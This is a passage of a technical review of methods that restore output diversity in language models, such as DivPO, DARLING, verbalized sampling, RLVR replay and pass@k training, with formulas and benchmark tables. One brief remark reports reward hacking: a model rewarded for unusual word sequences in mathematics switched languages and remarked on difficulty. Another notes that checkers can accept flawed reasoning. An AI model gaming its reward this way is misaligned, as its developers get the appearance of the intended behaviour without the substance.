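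Average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks stayed within 1.4 points of that of ordinary SFT at every model size, and the largest model scored 36.4% on GSM8K, compared with 35.4% for ordinary SFT.

The main drawback is that the method has to begin before pretraining. Applying only the fine-tuning step to an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model raised variety from 6.64 to 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method. Annotating the pretraining text took about three days on eight H100 processors, longer than the two days needed to pretrain the largest model. Developers can reuse the tags for models of any size, so annotation would take up a smaller share of the total compute for a larger model.

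### Rewarding good answers that are unusual

Developers who start from a finished base model can instead change how preference training or reinforcement learning treats common answers. Suppose a model writes seven stories for one prompt. Five are about a lighthouse, one is about a bus driver and one is incoherent.

| Story | Quality score | Other stories that differ from it | Quality × share that differ |
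|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse 1 | 0.9 | 2 of 6 | 0.30 |
| Lighthouse 2 | 0.8 | 2 of 6 | 0.27 |
| Lighthouse 3 | 0.6 | 2 of 6 | 0.20 |
| Lighthouse 4 | 0.3 | 2 of 6 | 0.10 |
| Lighthouse 5 | 0.2 | 2 of 6 | 0.07 |
| Bus driver | 0.8 | 6 of 6 | 0.80 |
| Incoherent | 0.1 | 6 of 6 | 0.10 |

DPO typically trains on the best and worst answers, so it would teach the model to prefer the first lighthouse story to the incoherent one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but chooses a different pair. The method, DivPO, puts answers near the top of the score range into one pool and answers near the bottom into another. It then trains the model to prefer the most unusual answer in the high-scoring pool to the most common kind in the low-scoring pool.

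The setting ρ determines the size of the pools. With ρ at 25%, the good pool in the example contains scores of at least 0.7 and the bad pool scores of at most 0.3. DivPO would therefore teach the model to prefer the bus driver story to one of the weak lighthouse stories. At ρ = 0, DivPO is the same as DPO, and a larger ρ lets lower-quality answers into the good pool.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO by asking Llama 3.1 8B for random personas, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before DivPO training, the model called more than 10% of them Astrid. DivPO raised the share of unique attributes by up to 30.1% over the original model and by up to 45.6% over a DPO run that generated new answers during training. It also produced higher-quality answers than that run. In a second task, the model wrote five keywords for each story title. Variety increased by 74.6%, with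 win rates similar to those of standard methods. The paper calls this story diversity, but the result may not carry over to full stories. The main extra computation is sampling and scoring a large pool of answers, 100 per title in this task.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the last column of the table as the reward in reinforcement learning. Its method, DARLING, uses a classifier to decide which answers have the same meaning. DARLING then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, and compares the result with the group average. In the example, the average is 0.26. The bus driver story scores 0.54 above it, the best lighthouse story only 0.04 above it, and the incoherent story 0.16 below it.

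If we added the two scores instead, the incoherent story would get 1.1, slightly above the average of 1.05, and training would make it more likely. In practice the choice mattered less. Li and colleagues also tried putting the scores on the same scale and then adding them, which did nearly as well as multiplying them.

The model is Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 10,000 real user requests. Win rates come from GPT-4o's judgements on AlpacaEval, a general test of assistants. The last column gives the average number of distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench.

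| Training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released chat model | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DARLING also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the fairest comparison is with the third row. Against that version, its quality advantage is 2.6 points instead of 6.5, but it still gives more than twice as many distinct answers. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, DARLING raised the number of distinct answers from 2.95 to 4.26, while ordinary GRPO reduced it to 2.31.

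NoveltyBench may overstate DARLING's performance, because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human labels used for the benchmark's classifier. In a separate creative-writing test judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 8-billion-parameter model's rating rose from 636 to 905. Compared with similarly rated models, it did best on originality and avoiding clichés.

One example suggests that DARLING can also make a model explain more than the user wants. A user asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. The DARLING version suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but it justified each choice at length.

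### A separate weight for variety

The usual KL penalty in preference training does two jobs. Writing q for the reference model and π for the model in training, it equals

KL(π‖q) = H(π, q) − H(π)

The first term, the cross-entropy, is large when the model writes text that the reference model considers unlikely. The second is the model's entropy. The penalty therefore discourages unlikely text and encourages variety, with the same weight β for both. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give variety its own weight, α. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximises

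average reward + α H(π) − β H(π, q)

and its optimum is proportional to q(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α). For preference pairs, the DPO version increases

α ln(π(a)/π(b)) − β ln(q(a)/q(b))

where raters preferred a to b. Setting α equal to β gives ordinary DPO.

In the earlier example of raters who split 60–40 between answers A and B, A gets 98% of the probability at α = β = 0.1. Raising α to 0.2 reduces this to 88%, and α = 1 restores the 60–40 split.

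The formula also shows why α can't rise without limit: a larger α weakens the reference model's influence, which favours sensible text. Suppose the reference model makes a good answer a million times as likely as a particular piece of nonsense. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, this contributes a factor of 1,000 to the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum. With α = 1, it contributes a factor of only about 4, so keeping the nonsense unlikely depends almost entirely on the reward. Slocum and colleagues got their best results at values of α between these extremes.

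They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and compared quality and variety over a range of settings. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature on all nine combinations of a quality measure and a variety measure, but it beat every sampling method they tried, including min-p and top-p, on only six. Sampling methods are therefore worth trying first, since they need no retraining. Training also fixes α for every request, whereas a user can raise the temperature for a story and lower it for a calculation.

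### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues developed *verbalized sampling*, in which the user asks the model for five answers, each with a probability. The user can ask for answers drawn from the full range of possibilities, or only for those with a probability below 0.10. They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, whereas its most typical response to a request for a distribution of jokes contains several different ones.

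Across poems, stories and jokes, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer at a time. Human ratings improved by 25.7%, and variety reached 66.8% of the base model's level. More capable models benefited more. The method works on closed commercial models because it needs no access to weights or token probabilities. Quality falls if the user asks for too many answers in one reply, so Zhang and colleagues recommend several calls with a few answers each. Someone who wants only one answer still has to generate the others.

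Asking for probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers, using simple questions with up to 50 answers each. GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 84.3% when it also had to give probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 88.6% with the plain request and 89.8% with probabilities. For Llama, the placement of the instruction mattered more than the request for probabilities. Its coverage was only 79.2% when the verbalized-sampling instruction was in the system prompt, where Zhang and colleagues put it.

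The probabilities can still be useful to someone who wants a realistic distribution. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states, its stated probabilities closely matched how often the states appear in a large collection of web text. Someone who wants every state to be equally likely would do better to ask for the whole list and have a program pick from it at random.

A prompt should also name the differences that matter for the task. A novelist could ask for five openings with different narrators and conflicts, and someone choosing a career could ask for options that suit different priorities. A program can pick the setting, narrator and theme at random before it writes each prompt, which imitates the tags in annotation-anchored training without retraining. However, Li and colleagues point to two comparisons in which prompts for variety often reduced quality.

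### Why a prompt can work here but not in Countdown

In the number game Countdown, asking the model for a different method barely helped. Jokes and stories are easier to vary because almost any new subject can lead to a valid answer. The model doesn't need to recover a particular idea that training has made rare, and it can use its previous answers to avoid repeating itself.

A Countdown problem with four numbers and four operators has 16 possible openings, and on average only two or three lead to a solution. The model can't easily identify those openings without doing the calculation. Asking for a different opening is therefore much like asking for a guess, and training has made the model less likely to pick the openings it abandoned.

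Prompts can also fail on open-ended tasks if the model has steerability loss and no longer follows them. Such a model needs further training.

### The cost of a higher temperature

Temperature acts on every token, so small risks add up over a long answer. Suppose that at one point in a story only one word fits, with a probability of 99%, and 1,000 unsuitable words share the remaining 1% equally. A temperature of 1.2 raises the chance of drawing an unsuitable word to 6%, and a temperature of 1.5 raises it to 32%. Min-p sampling would remove all the unsuitable words because each is far less likely than the one that fits.

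Slocum and colleagues show the effect in two-sentence stories about a doctor. At the normal temperature, their DPO model kept naming the doctor Dr. Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, it produced more names, but one story broke down into fragments of computer code.

Raising the temperature moderately can help if a system starts from a low setting. GPT-5.4 scored the variety of stories from Springer and colleagues' ordinary 2.5-billion-parameter model at 5.07 at a temperature of 0.6, 7.39 at 1.0 and 6.41 at 1.1. The annotated model did better at every temperature tested. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that chat models' outputs remained similar to one another even at high temperatures.

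### When models keep reading their own output

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) present the strongest contrary evidence in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. They had three copies of a model talk to one another for up to 1,000 rounds without a topic, task or outside information. They used embeddings to measure how far each conversation moved from its opening and how much separate conversations differed. The conversations kept adding new words but soon stopped reaching new subject matter. Discussions between people on Reddit, matched for topic and length, covered a wider range of subject matter.

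Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of intervention, including higher temperatures, explicit requests for variety, mixing models from different families, larger groups and random disturbances every 30 rounds. None reliably produced more varied and coherent conversations. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 about 36-fold, but the average distance between its conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02.

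Reinforcement learning for variety was the only intervention that significantly increased the distance between conversations. But when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that each conversation had broken down into repeated nonsense, which differed from one conversation to the next.

The study leaves open whether variety can be restored in such systems. Most conditions had only three conversations per model, so the tests could have missed moderate improvements, and Kong and colleagues note that they tried only one or a few versions of each method. Distance from the opening also penalises a conversation that explores one subject in depth. By the normalised Vendi score, which doesn't use the opening as a reference, variety fell by only 0.020 between the early and late rounds, while the gap between models and people was 0.313. The evidence that the models' conversations are less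 varied than people's is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lose variety as they go on.

The result partly carries over to a single model. When Kong and colleagues had one model keep responding to its own text, its movement slowed in the same way, so the effect does not require interaction between models. But asking for five ideas in one reply does not involve a loop of hundreds of rounds. In that shorter setting, Cui, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*, found that asking one model for several ideas in a single reply gave the most variety, without making the ideas less logical. Groups did worse because models working in parallel often came up with the same ideas, whereas a single model could avoid repeating ideas already in its reply.

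Reading earlier output therefore seems to help over a short list but not over a very long conversation, and these experiments don't show where the benefit ends. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) attribute the collapse more to how models interact than to the models themselves, and recommend preserving independence and disagreement. A cautious design would keep sessions short and give each one different source material. Restarting from the same prompt probably isn't enough, since Kong and colleagues' separate conversations also resembled one another.

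### When to leave narrowing alone

Narrowing does not need fixing if the lost outputs were errors or the task has one right answer. Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, and that extra variety helped only on hard problems when the model was allowed many attempts.

Restoring variety is less clearly useful for news summaries. Karouzos and colleagues found a large loss of variety in them, but a judge model preferred the base model's summaries to reference versions 26–48% of the time, and those of the final Think and Instruct models 83–95% of the time. Making these summaries more varied could easily make them worse. For advice, one answer that includes the main options may be enough.

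### Checking that the new answers are good

Suppose a higher temperature increases the number of distinct ideas in 50 answers from 10 to 25. If all 10 original ideas were usable but only 9 of the 25 are, the user is worse off. An evaluator should therefore draw the same number of answers before and after a change, have people remove the unusable ones, and count the distinct ideas that remain.

The evaluator should also use a different variety score from the one that training rewarded. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences in mathematics, the model began to switch languages and comment on how hard the problem was.

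A new method should also beat a change of temperature. The evaluator can test the original and retrained models at several temperatures, plot quality against variety, and check whether the retrained model offers more variety at the same quality. If the two curves overlap, the developer could have got the same result without retraining.

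## Why reinforcement learning stops producing rare solutions

Models trained with RLVR lose rare correct solutions because they learn only from the answers they sample, and each update changes what they sample next. This happens even though RLVR rewards every correct answer equally and, with a KL penalty, the ideal end point of training would leave each rare correct solution at least as likely as it was at the start.

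### Learning from a group of answers

RLVR is usually *on-policy*, meaning the model trains on answers its current version has written. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average of its group, often of eight answers. If five of the eight are right, the average is 0.625, so before any rescaling each right answer scores +0.375 and each wrong one −0.625. The update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and the updated model then writes the next group.

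Suppose the model uses a certain correct route in 2% of its answers. The chance that a group of eight answers doesn't include that route is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. In those groups, only correct answers by the usual route get credit, and the rare route can become less likely because probabilities sum to 1. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simplified model that the total probability of correct answers can rise while the correct answers missing from the group become less likely.

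If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. When the model solves a question 1% of the time, all eight answers are wrong in 92% of groups. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a model had to enter a passcode of three colours. When the code was green-blue-red, the model already succeeded in 60% of attempts, and GRPO raised this to 100% within eight updates. When the code was red-red-green, groups of 256 attempts contained no success, and the model learned nothing. An agent that kept a list of failed codes would eventually have found the right one by elimination, but GRPO keeps no such list.

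### Two equally good routes

Suppose a question has two correct routes, and the model uses route A in 80% of its correct answers and route B in 20%. To isolate the effect of chance, assume that the model always answers correctly, and that each round of training samples eight answers and sets each route's probability to its share of those eight. In 17% of runs, B is missing from the first eight answers, and its probability then stays at zero. After two rounds, B has disappeared in 32% of runs. B's average share across many runs stays at 20%, but each run eventually keeps only one route, which is A in 80% of runs.

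Smaller updates slow the drift. If each update moves the model only a tenth of the way towards the group's shares, variety falls about 100 times more slowly.

GRPO differs from this example in two ways. It stops learning from a question once every answer is right, so the drift needs some wrong answers to continue. It also favours the common route even without any sampling noise. Suppose the model starts with 40% A, 10% B and 50% wrong answers. In a very large group, each right answer gets the same credit, but four times as many of them use A. In the simplest model of training, which Plyusov and colleagues also analyse, each route has its own score inside a softmax, and on average an update changes that score by

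η × p × (reward − average reward)

where η is the step size and p is the route's current probability. A's score therefore rises four times as fast as B's. To keep the ratio of A to B at 4 to 1, both scores would have to rise by the same amount. The table follows this rule in small steps, with groups so large that chance plays no part.

| Wrong answers left | Route A | Route B | Route B if the ratio had stayed at 4 to 1 |
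|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 59% | 11% | 14% |
| 10% | 82% | 8% | 18% |
| 1% | 96% | 3% | 20% |

B gains a little at first, while errors are still giving up probability, and then loses most of its share to A.

The objective rewards A and B equally, so it causes none of this. The update rule shifts the balance towards A however many answers the model samples, and finite groups add random losses that are hard to reverse. If B falls to 0.1%, it appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers, so it rarely gets the reinforcement it needs to recover. These calculations treat the routes as separate, but in a real network they share parameters, so reinforcing one can help or harm another.

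### Why medium-sized groups can do the most damage

Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare route. But very small groups can also protect it, because they are often all right or all wrong and then change nothing. If a question's success probability is s and the rare correct route has probability τ, a group of N answers trains the model without containing that route with probability

(1 − τ)^N − (s − τ)^N − (1 − s)^N

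The first term is the chance that the group lacks the route. The other two subtract the chance that the group lacks it and its answers are all right or all wrong. The second column of the table applies this formula to a question with s = 50% and τ = 2%. The other columns show results from Plyusov and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5 7B with different group sizes and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks.

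| Answers per group | Groups that train the model but miss the route (calculated) | Correct at one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 81% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 84% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 72% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 52% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

The base model solved 10.9% of problems in one attempt and 70.5% within 256. Coverage was lowest after training with groups of eight, a common choice, and recovered with larger groups. Correct solutions that the base model rarely wrote also lost the most probability with groups of eight. The columns agree only in shape, because real questions have many different values of s and τ, and the results come from one set of runs on one model. Missed routes also can't explain why training with groups of two raised coverage above the base model's, so solutions to some problems must have become easier to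 reach.

### Entropy as an explanation

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, propose a more general account, in which RLVR uses up the randomness that a model needs to find new solutions. They tracked token entropy during RLVR on 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. When nothing in the training held entropy up, a simple formula fitted the relation between the two:

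R = −a exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on validation questions, H is token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and data set. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, accuracy rises from 34% at an entropy of 0.6 to 43% at 0.3, and reaches its maximum of 50% at zero entropy. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

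Entropy falls when the answers a model already favours earn above-average rewards. Suppose a model gives two options probabilities of 90% and 10%. If training raises the first to 95%, entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.20 nats. If training raises the second to 20%, entropy rises to 0.50 nats. Rewarding a rare answer therefore increases entropy, but the model has to sample that answer first. In the run that Cui and colleagues examined, likely answers earned higher rewards throughout, so entropy kept falling.

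They caution that the formula may not hold for every model or kind of training data. Later experiments show that a model can improve without losing entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with an extra term that held entropy near its starting level. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of the ordinary run, whose entropy had collapsed. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a programming test to +0.63 on a test of following instructions, but most of the correlations were weak.

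Jin and colleagues also identified causes of the collapse that developers control, including a lack of variety in the training questions and *clipping*, GRPO's limit on how far an update can move a token's probability. The usual upper limit is a 20% relative increase, so GRPO stops reinforcing a token that starts at 1% once it passes 1.2%. A token that starts at 90% can never reach its limit, which would be 108%. Raising the upper limit to 28% prevented the collapse.

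Preventing entropy collapse does not guarantee better results. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) found that a higher clipping limit kept entropy up, but accuracy still stalled later in training. It also warns that too much randomness can weaken the learning signal. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports poor results from several methods that kept entropy at a moderate level. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), other researchers have improved performance by lowering entropy, so it is unclear how much entropy itself affects performance.

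Average token entropy is also a poor detector of lost solutions. If a rare solution branches off at a single token of a long answer, losing it hardly changes the average. The average can even rise while a model's final answers converge, as it did for ProRL. A sharp fall in entropy is a good reason to check coverage, but steady entropy is weak evidence that the model can still produce rare solutions.

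### How training on one question can harm another

Competition between routes can't explain every loss. Plyusov and colleagues also trained models on mazes with only one accepted path each, and pass@k at large k still fell. In the simple model above, updates from a maze's own groups can only raise the probability of its correct path or leave it unchanged. The loss therefore probably came from updates on other mazes.

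*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that if each question had its own parameters and training followed the exact gradient, no question's success probability would ever fall. Liu then considers a model that shares a fixed set of strategies across all questions. Suppose strategy A solves 80% of the questions, B solves the other 20%, and the model uses each half the time. If training raises A's share to 90%, accuracy at one attempt rises from 50% to 74%. But accuracy on the questions that need B falls from 50% to 10%, and the share of all questions solved within four attempts drops from 94% to 87%.

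Liu proves that when each strategy is the only way to solve some questions, every gain in first-attempt accuracy makes at least one question harder. The proof assumes that the model uses the same mix of strategies for every question, but a real language model can learn to use different strategies for different questions. The proof therefore shows how sharing one mix across questions can cause losses, but not how often those losses are unavoidable in real models.

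### The same answers in a different order

Average accuracy can hide these losses. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) separates them from the gains by tracking each question's success probability through training. *Attained gain* is the rise from a question's starting probability to its highest so far, averaged over questions. *Unrecovered loss* is the drop from that highest probability to the current one, also averaged over questions. The net change in accuracy is attained gain minus unrecovered loss.

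| | Start | Best checkpoint so far | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Question 2 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Average | 20% | 75% | 50% |

Here the attained gain is 55 points and the unrecovered loss is 25. A developer who plots only average accuracy sees a rise from 20% to 50% and misses that the model now does worse on question 2 than it did at the start. Unrecovered loss also includes abilities that the model gained during training and then lost, which a comparison with the base model would miss. Noise can inflate both measures, because the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the true success rate. An evaluator can reduce this bias by using half of the sampled answers to choose each question's best checkpoint and the other half to measure that checkpoint's success rate.

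Shen and colleagues used these measures to test whether the order in which RLVR produces its training data causes forgetting. They ran GRPO and saved the successful answers that had earned positive scores. They then trained two fresh copies of the starting model on those answers with one pass of supervised fine-tuning, keeping GRPO's original order for one copy and shuffling the answers for the other.

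| Task and model | Solved within 64 attempts, ordered / shuffled | Attained gain, ordered / shuffled | Unrecovered loss, ordered / shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5 3B | 79.6% / 79.2% | 54.0 / 48.6 | 9.5 / 7.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 3B | 51.9% / 59.4% | 15.6 / 14.0 | 7.9 / 3.6 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 46.8% / 52.1% | 16.5 / 14.3 | 7.3 / 4.4 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5 3B | 84.7% / 85.1% | 28.4 / 25.4 | 4.7 / 2.9 |
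| Programming, Llama 3.2 3B | 71.2% / 77.6% | 41.8 / 37.5 | 12.4 / 4.3 |
| Programming, Qwen3 1.7B | 77.6% / 79.3% | 36.8 / 33.4 | 7.3 / 2.8 |

The ordered copies reached higher peaks but forgot more in all six settings. They solved fewer questions within 64 attempts in five settings, though two of the six differences were under half a point. With one attempt, they did worse in four settings and better in two.

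Both copies trained on exactly the same answers, so the difference must come from the order. In the ordered run, the last updates use only answers that the model wrote late in training, to questions it still sometimes got wrong. Questions it had already mastered are missing from these updates because groups in which every answer is right are dropped from the data. But this filtering is not the whole cause. When Shen and colleagues kept the correct answers from those groups, the ordered copies still did worse within 64 attempts in all six settings.

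This is strong evidence that order alone can cause forgetting, but it doesn't show how much of the loss in RLVR comes from order. Supervised training on successful answers leaves out RLVR's updates that make wrong answers less likely. Developers also can't shuffle the answers in a live run, because the later ones don't exist yet, but they can mix in saved earlier answers.

Forgetting can also end learning. On puzzles in which letters stand for digits, a GRPO run largely stopped improving within 150 steps. As the model forgot how to solve some puzzles, every sampled answer in their groups was wrong, and the share of training puzzles that gave any signal fell to zero. The final model solved 31.8% of the test puzzles in one attempt and the same share within 64 attempts, so it solved almost every puzzle either always or never.

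### How many successes does a rare behaviour need?

A rare behaviour can also become common if training rewards it often enough. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how often that is. They trained small models from scratch on nine million simple text games, so they controlled everything the models had learned before reinforcement learning. In a typical game, each try with a key has an 80% chance of opening a locked chest. But about one lock in 20 has changed, so the key never works and the player needs a hammer. After two failures with the key, there is a 57% chance that the lock has changed, so it is better to switch to the hammer.

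The researchers varied how often the games showed a player switching in time, and then trained the models with GRPO. When the games showed the switch in one in 23 of the decisions that followed two failures, 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 learned it. When they showed it in one in 232 or less often, none of 90 runs did, and GRPO lowered the probability of switching by a quarter to a half. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine obstacles tested, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some.

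The best predictor of success was the expected number of *successful groups*, meaning groups in which at least one attempt switches at the right moment and wins. If q is the chance that a single attempt at a problem does this, the expected number is the sum of

1 − (1 − q)^N

over all groups of N attempts in the run. The researchers calculated it from the base model before training. Half of the runs learned the switch when the expected number was about 35. With 10 successful groups, about one run in ten did, and with 80, nine in ten.

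This explains why large groups did badly when the total number of attempts stayed fixed. A run with 102,400 attempts can have 400 groups of 256 or 25,600 groups of 4. Only one lock in 20 has changed, so the hammer can earn a reward in about 20 of the large groups or 1,280 of the small ones. If each attempt has a 2% chance of switching to the hammer and winning, about 99 of those small groups will contain a win. In the experiment, 1 of 10 runs with groups of 256 learned the switch, compared with 9 of 10 with groups of 4. Plyusov and colleagues found better coverage with groups of 32 than with groups of 8, but their larger groups used four times as many answers per question.

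With more training, models learned some behaviours that had seemed unreachable. At the one-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch with four or eight times the original budget, almost exactly as expected from the count. Training on the same 400 problems eight times each, with groups of 256, raised the number of successful runs from 1 of 10 to all 10. Splitting a fixed budget into several fresh starts made success less likely, because each restart discarded earlier progress.

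The figure of 35 won't transfer directly to other models. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained only models with at most 85 million parameters, and only with GRPO. They repeated the tests with 12 changes to the training recipe or model size. The count of successful groups remained the best predictor, but some changes doubled or tripled the number needed. They also tried the game on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, but it made too many invalid moves to train with GRPO.

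The count also depends on whether problems share a skill. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the nine obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching to the hammer there rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned a general rule from the other obstacles. A mathematics problem may need a trick that no other training problem uses, in which case successes on other problems would do little to make that trick more likely.

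## Keeping rare solutions reachable during reinforcement learning

Developers can change RLVR so that the model loses fewer rare solutions, but the right change depends on how often the model still produces them. If it produced a solution earlier in the run but no longer does, developers can train it on a saved copy of that solution. If it still produces the solution occasionally, a different reward can give those successes more weight. If it never produces the solution, its own answers contain nothing to reinforce, so the solution has to come from another source.

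### Replaying earlier successes

To reduce the forgetting caused by the order of RLVR's training data, Shen and colleagues saved the model's correct answers and kept training on them, a method called *replay*. It maximises

GRPO objective on new answers + λ × average log-probability per token of stored correct answers

with λ set to 0.1. The second term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier work. It can therefore raise the probability of a solution that the model no longer samples, which GRPO can't do.

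Most stored answers belong to easy questions, because the model solves those most often. The method corrects for this by choosing questions to replay in proportion to their failure rate in the latest group of answers. If the model got seven of eight answers right on one question and one of eight on another, the harder question is seven times as likely to be replayed. After a replay, a question's weight drops to zero and recovers over one pass through the training data.

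The table gives scores before training, after ordinary GRPO, and after the same number of steps with replay.

| Task and model | Correct at one attempt (%), before / GRPO / replay | Solved within 64 attempts (%), before / GRPO / replay |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5 / 93.4 / 96.6 | 76.4 / 98.0 / 100.0 |
| Letter-digit puzzles, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.4 / 31.8 / 58.6 | 22.4 / 31.8 / 59.4 |
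| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 3B | 15.5 / 23.1 / 25.5 | 63.6 / 54.0 / 62.7 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 12.3 / 19.7 / 19.9 | 60.2 / 42.7 / 57.8 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 23.7 / 34.4 / 41.3 | 77.3 / 68.8 / 75.5 |
| Programming, Qwen3 1.7B | 32.2 / 63.0 / 65.2 | 84.8 / 70.3 / 83.7 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.4 / 66.7 / 67.0 | 85.8 / 80.0 / 83.5 |
| Programming, Llama 3.2 3B | 23.8 / 60.5 / 59.6 | 80.8 / 69.8 / 77.9 |

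In mathematics and programming, GRPO lowered pass@64 by 6 to 18 points. Replay prevented 60% to 92% of that loss, although pass@64 still ended 1 to 3 points below its starting level in all six settings. Replay also improved first-attempt accuracy in seven of the eight settings, mostly because the models forgot less. For the 8-billion-parameter model, replay reduced the attained gain from 28.2 to 22.1 points, but it reduced the unrecovered loss by more, from 17.5 to 4.5 points.

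On the letter-digit puzzles, replay nearly doubled the share solved, although the model still solved almost every puzzle either always or never.

Replay adds a moderate amount of computation. In most of these runs, each step used about one stored answer for every two new ones, and stored answers don't need to be generated or checked. However, replay gives the model more training per step, so the comparison doesn't hold computation equal.

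Shen and colleagues also tested a KL penalty towards the starting model as an alternative to replay. The penalty protects what the starting model could do, but not what the model learns during training. In mathematics, models trained with the penalty improved less and forgot more than those trained with replay. In programming, where the starting models already solved most problems within 64 attempts, a stronger penalty preserved that coverage but prevented much of the improvement.

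The other alternative compares each answer with the question's average reward over its last 64 or 128 answers, rather than the current group's average. A group of eight failures still produces an update if any of those earlier answers were correct. But the update can only discourage the new failures, because the method stores only the scores of past answers. On programming problems, it scored higher than ordinary GRPO with one attempt per problem and preserved some coverage, but less than replay did.

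Replay reuses any solution the checker accepted, including those that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Such solutions are most common on questions with few successes, which this method replays most. If the checker tests only the final answer, developers should therefore inspect a sample of the stored solutions.

### Training on pass@k

Ordinary RLVR maximises average accuracy, so a gain of one percentage point counts equally on every question. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, instead reward a model for solving a question at least once in k attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Differentiating with respect to p gives the value of a small improvement:

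k(1 − p)^(k−1)

With k = 8, this weight is 7.5 at p = 0.01 and 0.06 at p = 0.5, so a small improvement on the harder question counts about 120 times as much as the same improvement on the easier one. Under ordinary training, both weights are 1.

The simplest way to train on pass@k is to divide the sampled answers into batches of k and give every answer in a batch a reward of 1 if any of them is correct. This needs many samples, so Chen and colleagues derive a formula that averages over all possible batches. Suppose one of four answers is correct and k is 2. Three of the six pairs contain the correct answer, so the pair rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives successful pairs a score of +1 and failed pairs a score of −1. Each answer's score is the average over the pairs that contain it. The correct answer appears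 only in successful pairs, so it scores +1. Each wrong answer appears in one successful pair and two failed ones, so it scores −1/3.

If three of the four answers are correct, every pair includes a correct one, so the question produces no update. With 32 answers and k = 8, training on a question stops once 25 answers are correct, because any batch of eight must then include a correct answer. Stopping there keeps the remaining variety, but first-attempt accuracy stays below 100%.

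Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, makes the weights less extreme. With many answers per question, the question at p = 0.01 gets about 28 times the weight of the question at p = 0.5, compared with 5 times in ordinary GRPO.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Enigmata, a collection of puzzles. They also tried pass@k training followed by ordinary training.

| Training | 7B model, one attempt / k attempts | 32B model, one attempt / k attempts |
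|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% / 10.1% | 10.9% / 21.6% |
| Ordinary RLVR | 12.9% / 21.3% | 45.2% / 56.0% |
| Pass@k training | 17.9% / 29.8% | 44.5% / 57.4% |
| Pass@k, then ordinary | 30.8% / 40.6% | 46.8% / 57.9% |

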